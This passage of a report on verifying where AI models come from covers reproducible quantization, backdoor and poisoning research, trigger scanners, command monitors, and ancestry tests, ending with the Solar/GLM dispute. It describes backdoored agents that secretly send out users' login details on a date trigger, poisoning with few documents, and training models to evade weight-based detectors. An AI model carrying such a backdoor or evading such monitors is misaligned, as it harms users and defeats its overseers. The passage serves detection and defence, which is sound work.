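converter         llama.cpp b10448, x86, contraction off
4-bit copy        b7f2...0e
```

The clinic can compare the source hashes with the consultancy's signed list. Anyone with the listed files can repeat the conversion and check whether the result has the last hash. Most clinics wouldn't do this themselves, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders publish signed results, including any mismatches, in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose an altered copy if the settings always produce the same file.

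Existing proposals leave out some of these items. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that develops internet standards, includes a signed record with the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion program, but the record has no field for the calibration file or the build settings. The program's hash identifies the volunteer's copy, but it doesn't show someone with another type of machine how to build an equivalent one.

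Sharif's record also lists how far each layer of the quantized model departs from the original, so that a checker can reject unusually large errors. This is easier than an exact rebuild, but Liu and Tsai found that an approximate check can miss deliberate changes. In one of their tests, differences between machines affected 0.22% of the weights without any tampering, and changing a code at random typically moved a weight about 20 times as far as those differences did. They could therefore detect random tampering once it reached about 0.2% of the weights, even without knowing which of several setups had made the file. Below that level, about two million altered weights could go undetected in a model with 1.5 billion.

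An attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs to change far fewer of them. Liu and Tsai slightly changed the weights for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison would have detected all of these changes.

Checking a random sample of blocks doesn't solve the problem either. If somebody has altered m of a model's N blocks and a checker rebuilds k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is at least

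1 − e^(−km/N)

A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 of them are bad, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of catching one. If only one is bad, the checker has to rebuild nearly all of them. The checker normally has to download all the source weights anyway to confirm that they are the signed ones, so rebuilding every block is usually better than rebuilding a sample.

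A deployer can avoid relying on a repackager by verifying the original files and quantizing them itself. It then knows where the copy came from, even if another machine would produce different bytes. Some developers also publish their own quantized versions. For example, IBM's *gguf* describes an automated system that converts and tests the company's Granite models. A customer that already trusts IBM's weights can use IBM's copy without having to trust another company.

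### What an exact match leaves open

An exact rebuild shows that the conversion was faithful to the listed weights and settings, but not that the original weights were safe. If the consultancy's weights contain a backdoor, a faithful conversion may preserve it, and the rebuild will still match. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also prepare weights so that the harmful behaviour appears only after quantization. The manifest also identifies the calibration file, but doesn't show that whoever made it had good intentions.

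Reproducible software has the same limit, since a faithful build of malicious source code is malicious. Much of the variation between software builds comes from details such as dates and folder names, which developers can standardise without affecting what the program does. But Liu and Tsai found that the variation in quantized models is in the weights themselves, so publishers have to record the build settings or agree on ones that give the same result everywhere.

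A faithful copy of a model may still not work. Patodiya tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on 164 programming tasks, and seven files solved no more than six tasks each. All seven were heavily compressed versions of small models. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and every tensor matched, so those files had failed because the uncalibrated conversion lost too much information, not because someone had corrupted them. For one Qwen model, adding calibration raised the number of tasks solved from zero to between 76 and 113 at three of the four compression levels that had failed. The same uncalibrated method had worked on a smaller Qwen model, so a deployer can't tell from the method alone whether a copy will work.

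Test results for the original don't automatically apply to a working copy either. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their baselines. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same overall accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. ReferralSum's 16-bit model listed every medicine in 455 of the 500 test letters. Its 4-bit copy could get the same score and still leave medicines out of 20 summaries that had been complete before. The clinic therefore has to run its tests on the copy it will use.

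## Why can't benchmark scores show that a model's origin is safe?

If the clinic tests its 4-bit copy of ReferralSum on 500 letters and finds nothing wrong, it might decide that the model's history no longer matters. People often choose models by how well they perform. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) observe in *SilentCall* that thousands of people may download a fine-tuned model after checking little except its benchmark scores.

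Good benchmark scores show that a model can do a task. They are weak evidence that it has no backdoor, because whoever planted one would probably have chosen a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

### What a clean test result rules out

If a trigger appears in a fraction p of the clinic's letters, a letter picked at random misses it with probability 1 − p. The probability that n such letters all miss it is

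(1 − p)^n

If one letter in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that none of the clinic's 500 test letters contains it is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. The clinic would have to test about 30,000 letters to reduce that chance to 5%.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 tests without a failure, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.6%. If it handles 20,000 letters a year, it could still get up to about 120 bad summaries a year.

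Even this bound holds only if the test letters resemble the letters the model will later process. That is a fair assumption for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can send the trigger whenever they like, however rare it is in normal post. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank tests the model on a random set of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, and it sells applicants a tiny change to their form that gets any loan approved. The bank's test doesn't detect the backdoor because random applications practically never contain the trigger that the company's secret customers all put in their forms.

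A published benchmark also uses the same questions every time, so if none of them contains the trigger, rerunning the benchmark will not expose the backdoor.

### Guessing the trigger

Testers are unlikely to find a trigger by guessing at random because there are too many possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger has 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 possibilities. A million random guesses would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of finding the trigger. At a thousand prompts a second, trying every possibility would take about 4,000 years.

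The odds are often better than this, because a model may respond to part of its trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on random pieces of their five-token triggers. In a very small Google model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion weights usually needed three or more of the five tokens, and a third model family was harder to set off with fragments. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied a harmless trigger of three Latin words that makes a research model switch from English to French. Five of the six possible word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked about 70% of the time.

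How much this helps a tester depends on the model. If any one of the three tokens in the example above were enough, about 180 of the million random guesses would set off the backdoor. If it took two tokens in the right places, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that any of the million guesses worked. The tester can't know in advance which kind of model they have.

Ordinary triggers are much easier to hit. The backdoor in *SilentCall* activates when the software gives the model a date in 2026, so a tester who tried every year from 2020 to 2035 would set it off within 16 runs. But the tester would have to think of varying the date, and Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a region, an account or a topic could serve as the trigger just as well. Even with the right date, a tester who scored only the model's replies would miss the backdoor. The model does what the user asked and also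 sends the user's login details to an outsider, but its reply mentions only the requested work.

### Backdoored models with normal scores

In an early demonstration, *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited one fact in GPT-J-6B, a free language model with 6 billion weights, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

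This is weak evidence on its own. A benchmark for toxic language wouldn't be expected to include questions about the Moon, and the false answer didn't need a secret trigger, so any pupil who asked the question would have seen it. Huynh and Hardouin also worked for Mithril Security, which was promoting a tool for proving where models come from.

*SilentCall*, from September 2026, is a much better test. Pallakonda and colleagues started from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and made three backdoored versions of each. For each size, they also fine-tuned a clean control with the same settings on the same conversations, but without the harmful examples. They ran all ten models on 18 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety.

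| Model | Average score, 4B | Average score, 8B | Harmful action when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 | 52.1 | 55.5 | 0% |
| Clean control | 44.9 | 56.0 | 0% |
| Three backdoored versions | 45.5 to 46.2 | 55.4 to 56.1 | 99.6% to 99.9% |

The backdoored 8B models scored between 0.1 points below the original and 0.6 points above it. Without the trigger, they took the harmful action on at most 0.6% of requests.

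The smaller backdoored models scored 5.9 to 6.6 points below the original, but the clean control scored 7.2 points below it, so the fine-tuning caused the drop, not the backdoor. A buyer who used the average score as a security check would have rejected the clean model before the backdoored ones.

Scores on individual benchmarks varied more than the averages. On BBQ, a test of social bias, two of the backdoored 8B models scored 6 to 8 points below the clean control. Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one control of each size, so they can't tell whether this came from the backdoor or from chance. A deployer usually has no control and would see only a slightly low score on one benchmark out of 18.

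All of this evidence comes from one family of models with one trigger and one harmful action, so a different backdoor might lower the scores more. But an attacker can run the same public benchmarks before publishing and release only a version that scores well.

### How little poisoned data it takes

In *SilentCall* the publisher is the attacker, but an honest publisher's model can also pick up a backdoor from text that a stranger put on the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much poisoned text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

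The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion weights. Someone who read 10,000 random short passages from that text would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A complete and truthful list of sources on the model card would not have revealed the poisoning either.

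The number of harmful examples needed to plant a backdoor can vary. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data over 161 fine-tuning runs. They got no reliable backdoor from fewer than about 750 examples, but often got one from about 1,000. In some runs the model also misbehaved on more than 10% of ordinary requests, so a tester watching its actions would have caught it quickly.

Souly and colleagues did not find out whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of survival in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then gave them clean training as agents that carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger was a folder name that could easily occur on a real machine, the finished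 4B model ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a trigger made of rare symbols.

Before the agent training, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After the training, the agents built from the poisoned models also did about as well as a clean agent on ordinary commands.

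A poisoning rate of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant. But the attack still sometimes worked at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is not much more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. Nobody has run this experiment on models as large as most companies would want to deploy, so it's unclear how far the trend continues.

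### Backdoors that no test could find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if digital signatures are secure, no benchmark that people could feasibly write can reveal every backdoor. They showed that anyone can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that activates only on inputs carrying a valid signature. Without the secret key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. A benchmark is a list of inputs, so it would have to include such an input to reveal the backdoor.

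This result applies to testers who can only query the model. Someone with the weights might still notice the signature check in it. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester with all the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Neither kind resembles a modern language model, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites later work that extends such results to pretrained image models.

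Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. One alternative they discuss is verifying the training itself, which a later section covers.

In these constructions the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that attackers who can teach a model its trigger only through labelled examples can't get the same protection. If training on 1,000 labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it too. If the rule behind the trigger is too complicated for the defender's model to learn, the attacker's model could not have learned it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights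 fitted this prediction.

To use Kaneko's result, a defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a clinic deciding whether to install a model has none. The result is more useful after an incident, when investigators who have collected enough triggered inputs could work out the general rule and block new variants as well as the ones they have seen.

### Scores, files and copies

Scores also leave questions about origin open when no backdoor is involved.

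A benchmark score covers only the files tested. If a leaderboard lists a model by name alone, the model's publisher can replace the weights the next day and keep its position. Scores from the unquantized model also don't reveal an attack like the one by Egashira and colleagues, which appears only after quantization.

A model may also have seen the test questions in training, which researchers call contamination. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model can solve 60% of them without having seen them before. If it memorised the answers to 100 of them during training, it gets those 100 right and 60% of the other 400, which makes 340 out of 500, or 68%. Contamination can happen by accident when developers scrape the web, but a dishonest developer can also train on the questions deliberately.

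Contamination matters for origin because high scores attract people to unknown models. The consultancy's engineer chose the anonymous merged model because of its high score. Huynh and Hardouin imagined a government or other large organisation paying to get a poisoned model to the top of the Hugging Face leaderboard. A deployer can protect itself from an inflated score by testing the model on private material that has never been online, such as its own letters, but this does not protect it from a poisoned model.

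Finally, benchmark scores can't distinguish a legitimate copy of a model from an illegitimate one. If someone steals a company's weights and sells them under a new name, the stolen copy gives the same answers as the original under the same settings, so it gets the same score. The same is true of a copy that breaks its licence or one that an impostor uploaded. Two unrelated models can also happen to get the same score, so a match is poor evidence that a file is what its publisher says it is.

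A mismatch is more informative than a match. If the card reports 91% and the clinic gets 74% on the same questions with the same settings, either the files are different or something is wrong with the reported score. The clinic should find out which before going further.

### Looking for hidden behaviour directly

Most benchmarks measure average performance, but a tester who suspects a backdoor can look for it specifically. Pallakonda and colleagues detected their own backdoored models in three ways after benchmarks had missed them.

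The simplest defense was to inspect every command the model tried to run. A small classifier marked the commands that looked dangerous, and a second language model then read the conversation and judged whether the user's request justified them. Together they caught every harmful command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, or about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands daily. The test used the same harmful command every time, so the detection rate for other attacks is unknown. This kind of monitor can limit the damage if a model's origin turns out to be unsafe, but it can't show where the model came from.

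Another approach was to make the model behave more erratically. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how random their choice of words is. At a very high temperature, the backdoored models took the harmful action on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts with no trigger. The clean controls never did so in 12,000 trials. By the formula at the start of this section, a 2% rate gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing the action within about 150 prompts, which takes minutes. But Pallakonda and colleagues knew exactly which command to look for. A tester who doesn't would need a general way to recognise a harmful action, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tried that with other attacks.

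Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs no idea of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works like this:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue the text in 510 different ways.
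2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the output less varied, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

According to Khilar, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms. It is less reliable when the harmful output varies. *The Trigger in the Haystack* includes models that write insecure code when triggered, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of the six tested. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

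Triggers based on meaning may be harder still to find, because there is no fixed string to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds when a user seems obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. In a test of only the scanner's first step, one of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

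A detector can also monitor a model while it is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many tiny changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's confidence in its answer. If the answer comes from the model's normal workings, that confidence should rise and fall with the model's performance on a set of trusted examples. The link is weaker if a backdoor produced the answer. Given one triggered and one normal input, the method ranked the triggered one as more suspicious at least 98% of the time. However, it can flag a backdoor only after somebody has used the trigger, so it can't clear a model before deployment.

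Detectors that check a model's internal activity for a particular behaviour may rely on the wrong signs. Kulumba and colleagues applied simple classifiers, trained to recognise French from internal activity, to the model that switches to French. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered text, they classified the activity as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was about to answer in French.

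### Reading the weights

Two methods compare a model's weights with those of its parent. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a difference alone is no cause for suspicion. Pallakonda and colleagues asked whether their backdoored models had changed more than the clean controls. For each table of weights they calculated

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

where F(x) is the share of the model's weights that are below x and G(x) is the share of the parent's. They then took the largest D anywhere in the model.

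| Model size | Largest D, clean control | Largest D, backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the backdoored model had moved further from its parent than the clean model had. But the clean 8B model had moved about four times as far as the backdoored 4B one, so no single threshold would work for both sizes. The tester therefore has to train a clean control with the same settings as the suspect, and has to get those settings from the publisher, who may be lying. Pallakonda and colleagues haven't tested how closely the settings must match. They also used only one control per size, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

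Khilar's method, from November 2026, tries to read the trigger itself from the weights without ever running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This raw score, σ, is nearly useless alone, because fine-tuning the same parent tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual score among clean fine-tunes of that parent:

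z = (σ − μ) / s

Here μ is the token's average score among the clean models, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much that score usually varies. Suppose "the" scores 20 in the suspect model, with an average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, so its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores only 9 but has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 10, which makes it a strong candidate.

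In one of Khilar's experiments, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a real piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result.

False alarms are harder to judge because the method was tested on only six clean models. The first version flagged two of them, because those two had been trained more slowly than the models used for comparison. After a correction, it flagged none. But a method that wrongly flags as many as 39% of clean models would still pass all six at least 5% of the time.

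The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar trained eight models to evade detection, and the method did not rank the trigger first in any of them, although the backdoors worked as well as before. These experiments used only models with about half a billion weights or fewer and an artificial task about capital cities. Khilar cites another detector that reads only weights, which separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than guessing at 7 billion. Relying on either detector for a model the size of ReferralSum would be rash.

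### Which methods need to know the parent

The methods that work without the parent model are the ones a deployer can use when it knows nothing about a model's lineage.

| Method | Needs the parent model? | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting commands (Pallakonda and colleagues) | No | The commands the model tries to run |
| High-temperature testing (Pallakonda and colleagues) | No | The weights, and a way to recognise harmful actions |
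| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No | The model files |
| Comparison with trusted examples (Keenan and colleagues) | No | The weights, and a small set of trusted examples |
| Size of the change in weights (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Yes | A clean control trained with the same settings |
| Reading the trigger from weights (Khilar) | Yes | About five clean fine-tunes of the same parent, and a clean reference |

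The last two methods can fail if the model card misidentifies the parent. If the card names the wrong Granite model, for instance, the tester will measure differences that have nothing to do with a backdoor. A tester who doubts the card would first have to identify the real parent, using the ancestry tests in the next section.

Knowing the immediate parent may not be enough either. ReferralSum's backdoor came from one of the models that the anonymous account had merged. The merged model contains it too, so subtracting that model from ReferralSum would remove most of the evidence and leave mainly the consultancy's own harmless fine-tuning. The tester has to compare ReferralSum with an ancestor from before the backdoor, in this case Granite, and needs a reason to trust that ancestor. If the poison was already in the text used for the first round of training, as in the experiments by Hu and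 colleagues, the model has no clean ancestor.

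## Can a model's ancestry be tested from its weights or answers?

A tester who doubts a model card can compare the model with the parent that the card names. If the tester has both models' files, they can compare the weights. Otherwise they can compare their answers to the same prompts. Even unrelated language models are somewhat similar, because developers train them on much the same text with much the same methods, so the tester has to know how much similarity to expect between unrelated models.

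### What counts as unrelated

Developers fill a new network with random numbers before they train it. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from separate random numbers, even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other, meaning trained to imitate it. Independence is the null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester tries to disprove. A p-value measures the evidence against it by giving the probability that independent models would be at least as similar as the two being tested.

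Zhu and colleagues calculate a p-value by shuffling a model's neurons, the small units that each compute one number. A language model is a stack of blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, and the order of the neurons within a block doesn't affect the result. If models A and B are independent, A's first neuron should be no more likely to resemble B's first neuron than any other neuron in the same block of B. The tester shuffles the neurons within A's blocks 99 times and compares each shuffled copy with B. If A's original order matches B better than all 99 shuffled orders, the p-value is 1/100. Fine-tuning doesn't change the order of the neurons, so a descendant should match its parent best in its original order.

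Zhu and colleagues tried this, and faster versions of it, on 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified all 69. One descendant of Llama 2, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, starting from different random numbers, and the tests found no sign of a relationship.

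### Why reordering and rescaling defeat simple comparisons

Someone who wants to hide a model's parent can shuffle the neurons after fine-tuning. This doesn't change the model's answers, but the order of its neurons now matches the parent's no better than a random order would, so the shuffling test fails to detect the parent.

Rescaling works in a similar way. In many networks, doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it has no effect on the output. This invented block has two inputs, two neurons and two outputs:

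```
               Original    Neurons swapped    First neuron rescaled
Weights in      1  2            3  0                 2  4
                3  0            1  2                 3  0

Weights out     2  1            1  2                 1  1
                0  1            1  0                 0  1

Out × in        5  4            5  4                 5  4
                3  0            3  0                 3  0
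```

Each neuron has a row of incoming weights and a column of outgoing weights. All three versions behave identically, but comparing their weights number by number would show many differences.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared Llama 2 with its chat version by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and around 0 for unrelated lists. Shuffling the chat version's neurons reduced the similarity by 0.993.

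Zhu and colleagues get around this by pairing neurons that react alike to the same text. They repeat the pairing with a different set of weights and check whether the two results agree. This version doesn't give an exact p-value, but it also works on models of different sizes. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

### The residual-signature score

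Thakur and Khoury avoid pairing neurons altogether. Their score uses the product in the last two rows of the example, which neither swapping nor rescaling changes. It works like this:

1. For each block, multiply the outgoing weights by the incoming ones: M = W_out × W_in.
2. Remove the part that trained models have in common. Most language models are built from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Training tends to give M a strong diagonal in any such model, so the method subtracts the diagonal's average: R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal, d is the number of rows, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
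3. Match the blocks of model A to those of model B so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
4. Average the cosine similarity over the L matched blocks: score(A, B) = (1/L) × Σ cos(R_A, R_B).
5. Score A against several models known to be independent of it. Call A and B related only if their score is higher than all of these.

In the example, the diagonal adds up to 5, so step 2 subtracts 2.5 from each diagonal entry. R then has 2.5 and 4 in the top row and 3 and −2.5 in the bottom row. If light fine-tuning changed the product to 5 and 4.2 in the top row and 2.8 and 0.2 in the bottom row, the two versions of R would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Two unrelated blocks this small could also match by chance. In a model like Llama 2, R has nearly 17 million entries, so chance similarities average out to almost nothing.

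Thakur and Khoury trained eight small language models of about 30 million weights each and made altered versions of them. They reserved three of the eight for the final test.

| How the second model was made | Comparisons | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Adapter trained and folded into the weights | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
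| Pruned (30% to 70% of weights set to zero) | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled from the first model into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, and the gap between the two groups was also wide among public models. Compared with Llama 2 7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a well-known fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336, but this was still far above the highest score among seven independent models, 0.0004.

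The formal evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. With n independent models for comparison, the p-value cannot go below 1/(n + 1), which is 12.5% for seven models. Reaching the usual 5% threshold would take 19 independent models of the same shape, and most architectures probably don't have that many.

The method also requires both models to have the same number of blocks and the same width, and it can't show which model came first. Two separate fine-tunes of Granite would match both each other and their parent.

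A publisher who knows the method can try to defeat it. Thakur and Khoury altered a small test network until its score was as low as an independent model's, and this raised its error by only 1.5%. Nobody knows how much the same attack would hurt a large language model's performance. For now, a high score is good evidence of shared ancestry, but a low score doesn't rule it out if the publisher had a reason to hide the parent model.

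### Comparing answers instead

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test ancestry using only the models' answers. They give the suspect model and its possible ancestor the same unfinished sentences and count how often the next token is the same. They avoid sentences such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would finish the same way. They then repeat the count, replacing the possible ancestor with control models that are built for similar tasks but cannot be ancestors of the suspect.

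Suppose a suspect agrees with Granite on 450 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 430. A z-test divides the difference by the variation expected from chance:

z = (0.45 − 0.43) / √(2 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) ≈ 0.9

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the gap is no evidence that Granite is the parent. If the suspect agreed with Granite on 620 prompts, z would be about 8.5, which is far too large to be due to chance. The suspect has to agree with Granite significantly more than with every control. A standard correction for multiple tests keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

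That 5% doesn't cover similarity with other causes. With 10,000 prompts and the same percentages, z rises to about 2.8 and the small gap becomes significant, though the gap may only mean that the two developers used similar text. Nikolić and colleagues saw this effect when they added prompts, finding more of the real parents but also naming more wrong ones. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The models they tested had at most 4 billion weights.

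In those tests, the method picked the parent from a list. When Nikolić and colleagues instead tested a single suspected parent, as someone checking a model card would, nearly all their positive results were correct.

The test's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of the named parents were correct. Two medical models may agree often because both are medical, so a tester checking ReferralSum should include medical models that don't descend from Granite as controls.

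### Finding several ancestors at once

A model can have several ancestors, through merging or repeated fine-tuning. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors. They start with a pool of candidates and measure each one's distance from the suspect, for example as the share of prompts on which the next tokens differ. Then they repeat three steps:

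1. Find the candidate closest to the suspect.
2. Test whether it is closer than chance would explain. To do this, shuffle the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt, 1,000 times, and count how often the closest candidate in the shuffled data stands out as much as the real one.
3. If this happens in at most 5% of the shuffles, move the candidate to the set of ancestors and start again with the rest. Otherwise stop.

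Suppose the pool for ReferralSum contains the anonymous merged model at a distance of 0.20, Granite at 0.28, and three others at 0.61, 0.61 and 0.62. The method would move the merged model to the set, then Granite, and then stop because it could not distinguish the remaining three from one another.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set has at least a 95% chance of containing every true ancestor in the pool. This guarantee doesn't limit the risk of including an unrelated model, so it is more useful to a company that wants a shortlist for closer investigation than to one that wants to accuse a competitor. A separate proof covers that risk, but only if every true ancestor is closer by a clear margin to the suspect model than any unrelated model is.

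The method also assumes that all unrelated candidates are equally far from the suspect. This is often false in real pools, because models from one family tend to resemble each other. If an unrelated candidate is even slightly closer than the rest, the method will detect the difference given enough prompts, and may list that candidate as an ancestor.

The proof also has a gap. It assumes that the true ancestors are equally similar to the model and more similar than any other candidate, but Qiu and colleagues' measurements show that a grandparent is usually less similar than a parent. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover a chain like the one from Granite through the merged model to ReferralSum. Their experiments are more reassuring. When a pool of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The experiments used 455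 models with up to about 3 billion weights, and 100,000 prompts that cost about $22 to generate.

Methods based on answers can test a model available only through a provider's service. The newer method *Stemma* (2026) needs next-token probabilities from the suspected parent but only ordinary text from the model being tested. It assumes that the provider doesn't recognise the test prompts and change the answers, and Nikolić and colleagues make a similar assumption.

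Long additional training can also prevent this kind of test from detecting a relationship. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were, by one measure of next-token predictions.

### The dispute over Solar and GLM

In January 2026, the South Korean company Upstage faced a public accusation based on a similarity figure that had no baseline. Upstage had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government project that required developers to train their own models from scratch. Upstage's model card, *Solar Open*, describes the model as "trained entirely from scratch".

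Ko Seok-hyun, head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed on 1 January that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8% similarity in certain LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each block.

Upstage held a livestreamed briefing the next day. Digital Today reports that the company disclosed training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Its chief executive argued that these weights would look similar in any two large language models. Ko apologised on 3 January and said he had gone public before completing further checks because the model was a matter of national interest.

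Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* then showed that the error came from how LayerNorm weights behave. They start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so any two lists of them have a high cosine similarity. For example, (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises as the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives −1, the lowest possible value. Sionic AI applied this correction to real models and reported the results for each pair's most similar layer.

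| Models compared | Relationship | Cosine similarity | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi (from Microsoft) and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | About 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Solar was no more similar to GLM than Phi was. If Ko had compared GLM with Phi first, he would have seen that a figure of 96.8% was not evidence of shared ancestry. The corrected result doesn't prove that Upstage trained Solar from scratch, since LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of a model this size. Sionic AI itself recommends broader tests. Upstage's training records are more direct evidence. The next section considers how much such records can prove.

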